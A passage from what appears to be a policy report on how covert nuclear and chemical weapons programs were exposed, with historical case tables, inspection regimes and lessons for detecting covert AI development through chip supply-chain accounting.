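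The table covers seven cases. The starting dates are approximate and mark the beginning of the hidden work as a whole, often long before construction of the site that exposed it. The date of exposure is the year outsiders had firm evidence of the hidden plant or weapons.

| Program | Hidden work began | Exposed | Delay | What exposed it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Defeat in war, then inspections and a defector | Small amounts of enriched uranium |
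| South Africa, bombs | 1974 | 1993 | 19 years | Its own disclosure | Six finished bombs, already dismantled |
| Iran, Natanz | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | Intelligence agencies and an opposition group | Plant under construction |
| Libya, enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | 8 years | Spying on its suppliers, a seized shipment, then its own disclosure | A few centrifuges, no enriched uranium |
| Syria, al-Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Satellite images and photographs from inside | Reactor nearly complete |
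| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence | Underground halls without centrifuges |
| North Korea, enrichment | Late 1990s | 2010 | About 12 years | Purchases abroad, then its own disclosure | A plant with about 2,000 centrifuges |

The median delay is nine years, but it depends on which dates are used. Iran had worked on centrifuges since 1985 but broke ground at Natanz only around 2000, so the site itself stayed hidden for about two years. In two cases, governments had acted on earlier evidence. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and foreign pressure made South Africa abandon it. In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over its enrichment purchases. If 1977 and 2002 count as the dates of exposure, the median falls to six years.

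South Africa's was the only covert program that had produced finished weapons by the time outsiders had proof of it. North Korea had tested two bombs before its covert program was exposed, but their plutonium came from a reactor that other governments already knew about. In the other five cases, outsiders found the work before it had yielded enough material for a bomb, which counts as exposure in time to act. Iraq's exposure depended on luck, because nobody would have had the power to search the country in 1991 if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait the year before.

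Early knowledge has often failed to stop a program. The National Research Council recounts that the United States photographed the site of Israel's Dimona reactor in the late 1950s, and that it identified Pakistan's secret enrichment plant at Kahuta early enough to cut off aid in 1977 and 1979. Both countries still acquired nuclear weapons. American analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, but wrongly thought it would need three more years to start operating.

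### Iraq before 1991

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Iraq tried to enrich uranium in secret. It relied mainly on calutrons, machines with huge electromagnets that the Manhattan Project had used and that most Western experts considered obsolete. Part of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors found that none of the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was missing, but they had no practical way to look inside the other buildings.

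American intelligence also missed most of the program. The National Research Council writes that there was considerable evidence of a build-up in the 1980s, and that the coalition identified and destroyed key facilities during the 1991 war. But according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list on the eve of the bombing, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

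Most of what the world learned about Iraq's nuclear program came after Iraq's defeat, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers than the IAEA normally has. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, and in September they found documents on bomb design. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq finally handed over many more documents and admitted to a crash program to take uranium from its safeguarded reactors. According to Baker, Iraq had dropped that plan when coalition bombs happened to destroy equipment it needed.

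### Insiders, purchases and pictures

Information from insiders, or stolen from them, helped to expose at least four of the seven programs. The discovery of Syria's reactor at al-Kibar relied on both this kind of information and satellite imagery. Satellites had shown American analysts a large building in the eastern desert, but they could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. They showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israel destroyed the building that September. The IAEA had known nothing about it, and did not conclude until 2011 that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

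The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an Iranian opposition group, revealed the Natanz enrichment plant at a press conference in August 2002. Baker is persuaded that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. In September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA about Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it. Iran reportedly did so only because it had learned that Western intelligence knew about the plant. A state's disclosure can therefore be a sign that someone else has already found the program.

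Libya's foreign purchases helped expose its nuclear program. It had bought centrifuge parts from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and American and British intelligence had sources inside that network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying such parts diverted to an Italian port. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments, and two months later it renounced its weapons programs. Buying abroad had saved Libya years of engineering, but it also made Libya depend on a supplier whose other customers, including Iran and North Korea, had attracted attention too.

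Purchases alone were less conclusive in North Korea. The United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having an enrichment program. North Korea denied it, and by 2007 American officials had become less confident that the program was large. In November 2010 North Korea showed a modern centrifuge hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The hall was in an existing building at Yongbyon, the country's most closely watched nuclear site, where IAEA inspectors had been present until April 2009. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have built the plant from scratch in the 19 months after they left. He suspected that it had practiced at another site, which outsiders had not found.

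The IAEA is seldom the first to find a secret site. Baker examined the four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the fourth state, inspectors had special powers. The agency's ordinary procedures did not play the leading role in any of the four cases.

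Once inspectors had a site to ask about, they could use ordinary documents to expose a government's lies. Baker reports that Syria told the IAEA it had bought a material for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration.

### How often the material gave the program away

Fissile material seldom exposed covert nuclear programs. Outsiders did not first learn of the hidden work from missing or unexplained nuclear material in any of the seven cases. This weakens the argument that covert AI is harder to expose because it needs no fissile material.

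North Korea's earlier plutonium work is the best example of nuclear material exposing a deception. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. The inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated several batches over several years, and therefore more plutonium than it had declared. However, American satellites had already spotted the reprocessing building and North Korea had let the inspectors in, so the samples played no part in finding the site.

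In other cases, inspectors took samples after someone else had told them where to look, and the results served as confirmation. They found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran's centrifuge facilities and uranium particles in the ruins at al-Kibar in Syria.

A secret centrifuge plant is harder to detect than a secret reprocessing plant, partly because it releases so little material. The National Research Council describes an IAEA study of 26 air-sampling stations spread across the parts of a Middle Eastern region most able to support a secret plant. The stations would probably detect krypton gas from a small reprocessing plant across 85 percent of that area. A centrifuge plant making a bomb's worth of uranium each year might release less than a gram of uranium, which the same stations would detect across only 2 percent of the area.

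Controlled material still matters as proof. Careful accounting of it also seems to have discouraged cheating at declared sites, since Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under full safeguards. The accounting pushed states that wanted to cheat into building secret facilities, which cost more and involve more people.

Finally, an undeclared nuclear site is itself suspicious. States under full safeguards must report their nuclear facilities, and Baker points out that they generally have no peaceful reason to keep one secret. Without an agreement on AI, the owner of an unreported data center can say that nobody required a report. With no radioactive, countable material, a covert AI program would therefore probably be only somewhat harder to find than a nuclear one, but much harder to prove.

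### What changed after Iraq

The inspectors at Tuwaitha had done what their safeguards agreement with Iraq required, which was mainly to check declared material. The IAEA also had the authority to demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but Baker explains that in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first and hardly ever used this authority, even after Israel bombed al-Kibar.

The discovery of Iraq's covert program prompted the IAEA to make changes that needed no new treaty. It began to use satellite images, swipe samples that pick up stray particles, and intelligence from member states. It also asked states to report new plants earlier. The old rule required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, while the new one requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran had not yet accepted the new rule in 2002, so it could argue that it did not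 have to report the unfinished plant at Natanz. But it had broken other rules by experimenting with undeclared uranium.

The larger change was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997 as a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must report much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, closed nuclear plants, and the other buildings at its nuclear sites. The last category covers the gap Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha.

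Inspectors can visit any of these places at 24 hours' notice, with some limits. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country. A state that cannot grant access must try to satisfy them by other means, for example at a neighboring location. Asking for this access is politically much easier than asking for a special inspection, so the IAEA can follow up a tip before it has enough evidence to accuse anyone.

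The agency also searches public sources for tips. Krawec describes an internal database that uses keywords about nuclear technology to collect news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software estimates each item's relevance, and analysts check the results for their assigned countries. States can also volunteer trade data, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate.

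Baker writes that under its older safeguards agreements alone, the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. He knows of no major failure where the newer Additional Protocol was also in force. But he calls the protocol nearly untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it.

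The protocol partly worked in Iran. The IAEA used it to take samples at three suspected sites, and at all three it found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Other governments had pointed out at least some of these sites. It is unclear how long after the original work the samples were taken, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Checking for secret sites is slow even in ordinary countries. In 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

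The Additional Protocol's good record may partly reflect which states sign it. A government that intends to cheat has good reason not to sign, so the states that do are probably less likely to cheat. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if states could choose how much inspection to accept.

### Two false alarms

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging at a large underground site, later identified as Kumchang-ri. Intelligence analysts feared it would house a reactor or a reprocessing plant, either of which would have broken a 1994 agreement to freeze North Korea's plutonium program. North Korea first asked for $300 million to let Americans see the site. After months of talks it agreed to visits, and the United States increased food aid to the country.

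An American team visited the North Korean site in May 1999 and found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. Their emptiness proved little, because North Korea had had months to remove equipment. The layout was better evidence, since the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing. A second visit a year later found no significant change. Analysts had correctly identified a large secret excavation from satellite images but guessed wrong about its purpose.

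The mistake over Iraq had far worse consequences. In October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. They based much of this judgment on Iraq's purchases, especially of high-strength aluminum tubes that the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. American and British officials also said Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa, but some documents that seemed to support this turned out to be forgeries.

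IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American investigators who searched the country after the invasion concluded that the program had ended in 1991.

Saddam's record made the error easier to make. Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq in 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake, and Iraq's years of obstruction made innocent explanations sound like more lies. Similarly, an unexpected discovery, such as a large hidden AI cluster, could make analysts too quick to conclude that they had found another.

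Inspectors in Iraq and at Kumchang-ri got the right answer within months, but the United States accepted it only at Kumchang-ri. Chips, like aluminum tubes, have many ordinary buyers, so an intelligence agency looking for covert AI development should expect false alarms like the one in Iraq, and it would have fewer physical tests to resolve them.

### Iran's unlocated uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent in June 2025, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Inspectors cannot verify where that uranium is now. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to around 90 percent.

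On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Over 12 days, Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It has since admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

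Outsiders still have some evidence about Iran's enriched uranium. In a February 2026 report, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and noted regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in March that the agency believed the tunnels held a significant share of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). The agency and Western governments think most of the stockpile survived the strikes. But satellite images cannot show whether the vehicles are bringing repair crews or taking uranium away.

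In November 2026, after another war that year, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is inside the tunnels. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but inspectors have been unable to check this.

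Records of nuclear material lose their value once inspectors lose access to it. Intelligence agencies now have to track a stockpile that the IAEA had measured, which is difficult because stored material gives off little that is detectable from a distance. The National Research Council considers human sources the surest way to find a hidden stockpile.

The IAEA's public warnings have also led to little action. In September 2026 its board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China voted against, and either can veto a response.

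### The programs nobody found

The table can include only programs that were exposed. A state that secretly enriched uranium for a few years, gave up and destroyed its records would not appear in it. Suppose that covert programs come to light at a steady rate, half of them within nine years. A program abandoned after five years would then have about a two in three chance of ending undetected (0.5^(5/9) ≈ 0.68). The real figure could be higher, because the nine years come only from programs that outsiders eventually found.

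A known program can also have unknown parts. When President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that South Africa had built and dismantled six bombs, the IAEA gained access to the enrichment plant's production records, its former staff and any site it asked to see. According to the National Research Council, inspectors recalculated the plant's output day by day. The calculations implied that more uranium-235 had gone into the waste than the official accounts recorded, and measurements of some of the waste confirmed it. The inspectors found no sign of missing bomb material, but even though the program was small and the government was cooperating fully, their margin of uncertainty was just under 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

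The public date of a discovery can make a program look better hidden than it was, because intelligence services often keep discoveries to themselves for years. American officials said in 2009, for example, that they had been watching Fordow for some time.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programs remain secret. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which require others to know the weapons exist. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, he counts only Israel and South Africa as slow to announce it. Secret programs can also come to light when a state's leaders or interests change, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

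The second reason should also apply to AI, although a confession made decades later would do little to help stop a project. The first reason applies less well, because a government that used a secret model to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks would lose much of its advantage by announcing it. A list of exposed AI programs might therefore omit the most successful ones.

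## How covert chemical programs came to light

Chemical weapons programs resemble AI development more closely than nuclear programs do. Their inputs also have civilian uses, their plants look ordinary, and they need no test that instruments abroad could detect. If these features make a program hard to expose, covert chemical programs should have stayed hidden longer than nuclear ones.

The table covers six cases, with approximate starting dates. The first four predate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1997. Only the last two tested the treaty's inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In both, a government left some weapons out when it declared the rest.

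| Hidden work | Began | Exposed | Delay | What exposed it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Novichok nerve agents | About 1971 | 1992 | About 21 years | A chemist's newspaper article | Agents developed and tested |
| Libya, Rabta plant | About 1984 | 1988 | About 4 years | Western intelligence, then journalists | Plant almost ready to produce |
| Iraq, VX nerve agent | 1985 | 1995 | 10 years | A defection, then documents | Industrial production, since ended |
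| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin plant | 1993 | 1995 | About 2 years | Residue in soil and two attacks | Sarin made and used |
| Libya, undeclared mustard gas | 2004 | 2011 | 7 years | Fall of the government | Filled shells and bombs |
| Syria, undeclared munitions | 2013 | 2026 | 13 years | Fall of the government | Bombs and rockets |

The median delay is eight and a half years, about the same as the nine years for nuclear programs, but the chemical programs were further along when outsiders had firm evidence. Excluding the two leftover stocks, three of the four chemical programs had already made their weapon agent by then, while only one of the seven nuclear programs had finished bombs. A nuclear program spends years accumulating fissile material, but a chemical plant can make a usable amount of agent soon after it starts running.

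### Novichok and a warning nobody heeded

The Soviet Union had the largest chemical warfare infrastructure in the world, according to NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview*. Other governments knew about its huge chemical arsenal but had missed a program codenamed Foliant, which developed a new family of nerve agents called Novichok, or "newcomer". The program was especially sensitive because Mikhail Gorbachev had renounced the production of chemical weapons, as the reporter who later broke the story recalls in NDTV's *What a Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok* (2018).

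Vil Mirzayanov worked for almost three decades at the Moscow institute behind the Novichok program, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* (2018). Part of his job was to check that foreign spies could not detect chemical traces outside the institute. He first tried to warn the world in a Moscow tabloid in 1991. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the West did not react but his superiors did, and he lost his job the following February.

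In September 1992, the month negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, Mirzayanov tried again. He and another scientist, Lev Fedorov, published an article in *Moscow News*, and Mirzayanov gave interviews to *Izvestiya* and the *Baltimore Sun*. According to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016), the security ministry arrested him for revealing state secrets and held him for 11 days before reformist legislators secured his release. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994.

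The arrest made his story more believable, because a government can hardly prosecute someone for revealing a secret program that does not exist. Yet in 2018, British investigators identified Novichok as the poison used on the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and the Russian foreign ministry responded by denying several times that it existed, as the Russian investigative outlet Proekt points out. Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks only six months before the poisoning. It never declared the Novichok program, although other governments had known its name and institute, and known of a willing witness, since 1992.

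### Iraq's VX

Iraq used chemical weapons openly against Iran in the 1980s and admitted to a large stock after its defeat in 1991, but it hid how far it had got with VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents. UNSCOM, the commission that the Security Council created to disarm Iraq, received Iraq's first full chemical declaration in 1992. Over the next two years, governments told UNSCOM what Iraq had bought from their countries. According to an account published by FAS, this information contradicted the declaration and revealed large gaps in it.

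In March 1995, Iraq replaced the declaration with one that said it had worked on VX only from April 1987 to September 1988, in laboratory quantities, and had given up because the product was of poor quality. In June, UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq had met most of the requirements on chemical weapons and missiles, though some uncertainties remained.

Iraq's chemical weapons program was much larger than Iraq had declared, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), a report to the Security Council. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs for years, defected to Jordan in August 1995. The government then invited the inspectors back and blamed Kamel for hiding information from them. On August 20 it directed them to his farm, where a locked chicken house held well over half a million pages of documents. Most were about nuclear work, but the chemical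 papers showed that Iraq had pursued the nerve agent VX from at least May 1985 until December 1990. UNSCOM concluded that production had reached an industrial scale. Iraq then admitted making 65 tonnes of a precursor used only for VX, enough to make about 90 tonnes of the agent. The papers also showed at least $100 million in purchases that Iraq had never declared.

By October 1995, UNSCOM had carried out more than 200 chemical monitoring inspections and had 19 air samplers at six production sites. The inspections and samplers could detect new production, but Iraq had stopped making VX before the inspectors arrived. Only old records, leftover materials or people who knew about the earlier production could reveal it.

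Iraq gave up the papers before Kamel had told UNSCOM anything, because it feared what he might say. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) dates his interview in Amman to August 22, two days after the visit to the farm. Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered Iraq's chemical weapons destroyed. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited his defection mainly as proof that Iraq lied, but investigators who searched the country afterward found no stockpiles.

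### Three factories

Libya said its plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, would make medicines. In 1988 American officials said publicly that it was for chemical weapons. They had satellite images and had reportedly intercepted calls in which Libyans asked their West German supplier, Imhausen-Chemie, for help after a toxic leak. The West German government at first said it had no proof, although its agencies had received warnings for several years. Press reports and American pressure forced an investigation, and in 1990 a court sent the company's head to prison.

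The Americans were right about Rabta's purpose but probably overestimated its output, which they put at around 100 tonnes of agent. NTI's *Libya's CW Capabilities* (2011) lists 20 to 23 tonnes of mustard gas and reports that inspectors found precursors for sarin but no sarin. Libya later converted two of its three weapons plants to make pharmaceuticals, with the OPCW's approval, according to IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*. One of them was Rabta, which Libya had earlier claimed was a pharmaceutical plant.

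Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, built its sarin plant near Mount Fuji in 1993 and bought supplies through front companies. The plant was designed to make tens of tonnes but never worked properly. No Japanese law then banned making sarin. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police suspected a local man, himself a victim, who kept chemicals at home. That summer people living near the plant complained of strange smells, and by November a police laboratory had found sarin residue in the soil there. A newspaper reported the finding on January 1, 1995, and the group disguised the plant as a shrine. The police were still preparing their raids when members attacked the Tokyo subway on March 20, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

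In Sudan, the United States acted on much weaker evidence. On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, it destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles. U.S. officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to VX production. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the factory. A laboratory reported finding a VX precursor in the sample.

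Much of the case soon looked doubtful. The factory was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine, though officials had suggested that it made no ordinary medicines, and the UN had approved a contract for it to sell veterinary drugs to Iraq. Outside chemists suggested that the precursor might have legitimate uses and that the laboratory might have mistaken a pesticide for it. An American chemist hired by the factory's owner tested samples from the ruins and found no trace of the precursor. The US government opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, and in 1999 it released the owner's frozen assets after he sued. Senior officials continued to defend the strike. A clean sample from a bombed site cannot prove that the chemical was never there, but nobody has produced public evidence confirming the original finding.

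Libya and Sudan gave the same innocent explanation for their factories. It was false at Rabta, but no one has shown that it was false at al-Shifa. Several kinds of evidence agreed at Rabta, including a supplier's records, which investigators could examine. The case against al-Shifa relied heavily on one sample, which was a good reason to request an inspection but weak grounds for a missile strike. Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1999, so the OPCW had no right to inspect the factory before the strike.

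### The treaty's lists and routine checks

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon. Chlorine, for example, is allowed for treating water but not for filling bombs. Because inspectors cannot monitor every chemical, the treaty sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapon agents and their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Other chemical plants fall under a separate inspection regime.

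The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists can include only chemicals that their drafters know about and agree to name. Members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019, a year after the Salisbury attack. The convention's ban already covered these agents, but its reporting rules for listed chemicals applied to them only after they were added.

Each member declares its relevant plants, and inspectors visit some of them to check that the declaration is accurate. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections by June 2014 and had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. After 17 years, inspectors had probably never visited most of the declared industrial sites. These routine visits are cooperative and do not cover plants that a state has not declared.

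### What Libya and Syria left out

Libya joined the treaty in early 2004, declared its mustard gas and let inspectors watch it destroy the stock. By February 2011 it had destroyed 54 percent of the declared amount, according to the OPCW. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* gives the amount destroyed as about 13.5 tonnes, which implies a declared stock of about 25 tonnes. After rebels overthrew Muammar Qaddafi later that year, the new government declared more mustard gas, bringing the total to 26.3 tonnes.

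Qaddafi had therefore kept only about 5 percent of his mustard gas hidden through seven years of inspections. But that was the part closest to being usable. The declared gas was in bulk containers, while some of the hidden gas was already in artillery shells and aerial bombs.

Syria's omissions were much larger. It joined the treaty in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people. Within about a year, other countries had destroyed most of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. Inspectors soon noticed inconsistencies in the declaration. They have reported 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

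The inspectors knew Syria's account was incomplete but could not find the missing weapons until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities gave them documents, access to sites and interviews with former weapons experts. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now thinks more than 100 others may have been involved in the program. In May 2026 its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

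Even with the government's help, the search has been slow. By late May the inspectors had visited just over 20 of the additional locations, and 75 undeclared gas cylinders had disappeared from one site after Syria reported them. Syria has since submitted about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026). The OPCW has begun a reassessment of the whole program, including a complete inventory of its sites and munitions (OPCW, 2026).

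### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty's negotiators foresaw undeclared sites, so any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let inspectors into the site, and it can conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

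No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not ask for an inspection. Reports of chemical attacks in Syria continued after it joined the treaty, but Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that no member was willing to request a challenge inspection and that he had no power to start one himself. He set up a fact-finding mission instead. After attackers ambushed its team in May 2014, the mission worked mainly from neighboring countries, where it interviewed victims and collected samples. It investigated more than 70 allegations and confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 20 cases.

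*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition that bombed Syrian sites in April 2018 should have requested a challenge inspection under the treaty before using force.

Governments have understandable reasons not to request an inspection. A request can reveal what their spies know. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the owner has cleaned the site, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. It can also demand an inspection of its accuser's most sensitive laboratory. Since no government has ever made a request, the first one would look like an extraordinary accusation. The IAEA's special inspections have had much the same problem.

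In the latest case, the OPCW's Executive Council is examining allegations that Sudan's army used chemicals such as chlorine in the country's civil war, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). The *Washington Post* has published evidence of a secret chlorine stockpile, drawn from videos, documents and text messages. Some OPCW members have asked Sudan for an explanation under the treaty, a milder step than a challenge inspection, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

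### Searching for a program built from common inputs

Common inputs can still be traced when a program needs a lot of them. Libya depended on one foreign contractor for its Rabta plant, and before Kamel defected, records from Iraq's suppliers had already shown that Iraq's declaration was false. But many of the suppliers' governments shared what they knew only after a war. Aum Shinrikyo needed smaller quantities and bought them in Japan without raising alarm. The purchases for a large AI training run would resemble Iraq's, while those for research on a few chips would resemble Aum's.

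Chemical programs also leave physical evidence that AI programs would not. Soil near Aum's plant contained sarin residue, and barrels that inspectors dug up in Syria in 2025 still held traces of a weapon agent. A data center that has finished a forbidden training run and erased its records has no comparable residue to sample. The closest equivalents are documents and people, the same kinds of sources that revealed Iraq's VX to outsiders.

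Exposure did not stop chemical weapons production in any of the six cases. It came closest at Rabta, which the United States identified before full production, but Libya still made mustard gas there. Common inputs do not seem to have kept chemical programs hidden for longer than nuclear ones. But they left outsiders less time, because no step in a chemical program takes as long, or is as hard to explain, as making fissile material. A covert AI program would have the same advantage, although a large one needs far more electricity than any chemical weapons plant.

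## Whether AI chips can be counted like nuclear material

Many companies sell chemical precursors, but very few can make advanced AI chips. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) consider computing power a better point of control than data or algorithms, partly because it can be counted and few companies produce it. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this will last. A count of chips could expose a covert program, even without stopping it, if the chips unaccounted for are too few for the program's purpose.

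### From lithography machine to server

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits of the most advanced AI chips onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines to produce almost all of the world's most advanced processors. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found no alternative to this packaging at a comparable scale. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the finished chips into servers and sell them.

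The output of each production step can serve as a check on the others. Epoch AI estimates how much processor silicon, packaging and memory the industry supplies each quarter, and how much of it the known AI chips use. Inspectors with access to the factories' records could make the same comparison to look for unreported production. An H100 contains five working stacks of memory, so a secret batch of 200,000 H100s would leave a million stacks unexplained in the sales of three memory makers.

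The chain from uranium ore to a bomb handles the most material at the start. Mines in more than a dozen countries produce over 50,000 tonnes of uranium a year. Mills turn the ore into a powder, conversion plants turn the powder into a gas, centrifuges enrich the gas, and chemists turn the enriched gas into metal. One significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium requires about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. That is about a hundredth of one percent of annual production, so counting ore would be a poor way to catch a bomb program. The IAEA applies full safeguards only once the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or reactor fuel.

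Enrichment is a bottleneck in producing nuclear material, but a determined state can try to build its own enrichment plants, as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea did. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and expect this to remain true for some years. AI chip production should therefore be easier to monitor than fissile material production.

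AI chips become hard to count once they leave the factory. They go to commercial buyers all over the world, whereas highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium stay at a limited number of guarded sites. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

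Even TSMC has sometimes made chips for forbidden customers. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Chinese companies' AI work, some in violation of US rules. Huawei also stockpiled dies and memory before the rules took effect. Counting wafers would not have prevented this, because inspectors also need to know who the customers really are.

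### The margin of error in nuclear accounting

Inspectors cannot count plutonium piece by piece when a plant handles it as a solution or powder. They calculate a balance instead:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If nobody has taken any nuclear material, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero. It rarely is, because every measurement has some error and plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks.

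Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At a plant that size, an error of 1 percent in the material balance would leave 80 kilograms uncertain, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, inspectors would have to ignore any gap below about 186 kilograms to keep false alarms at 1 percent. They would then have a 90 percent chance of noticing a theft only if it reached about 290 kilograms, enough for some 36 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

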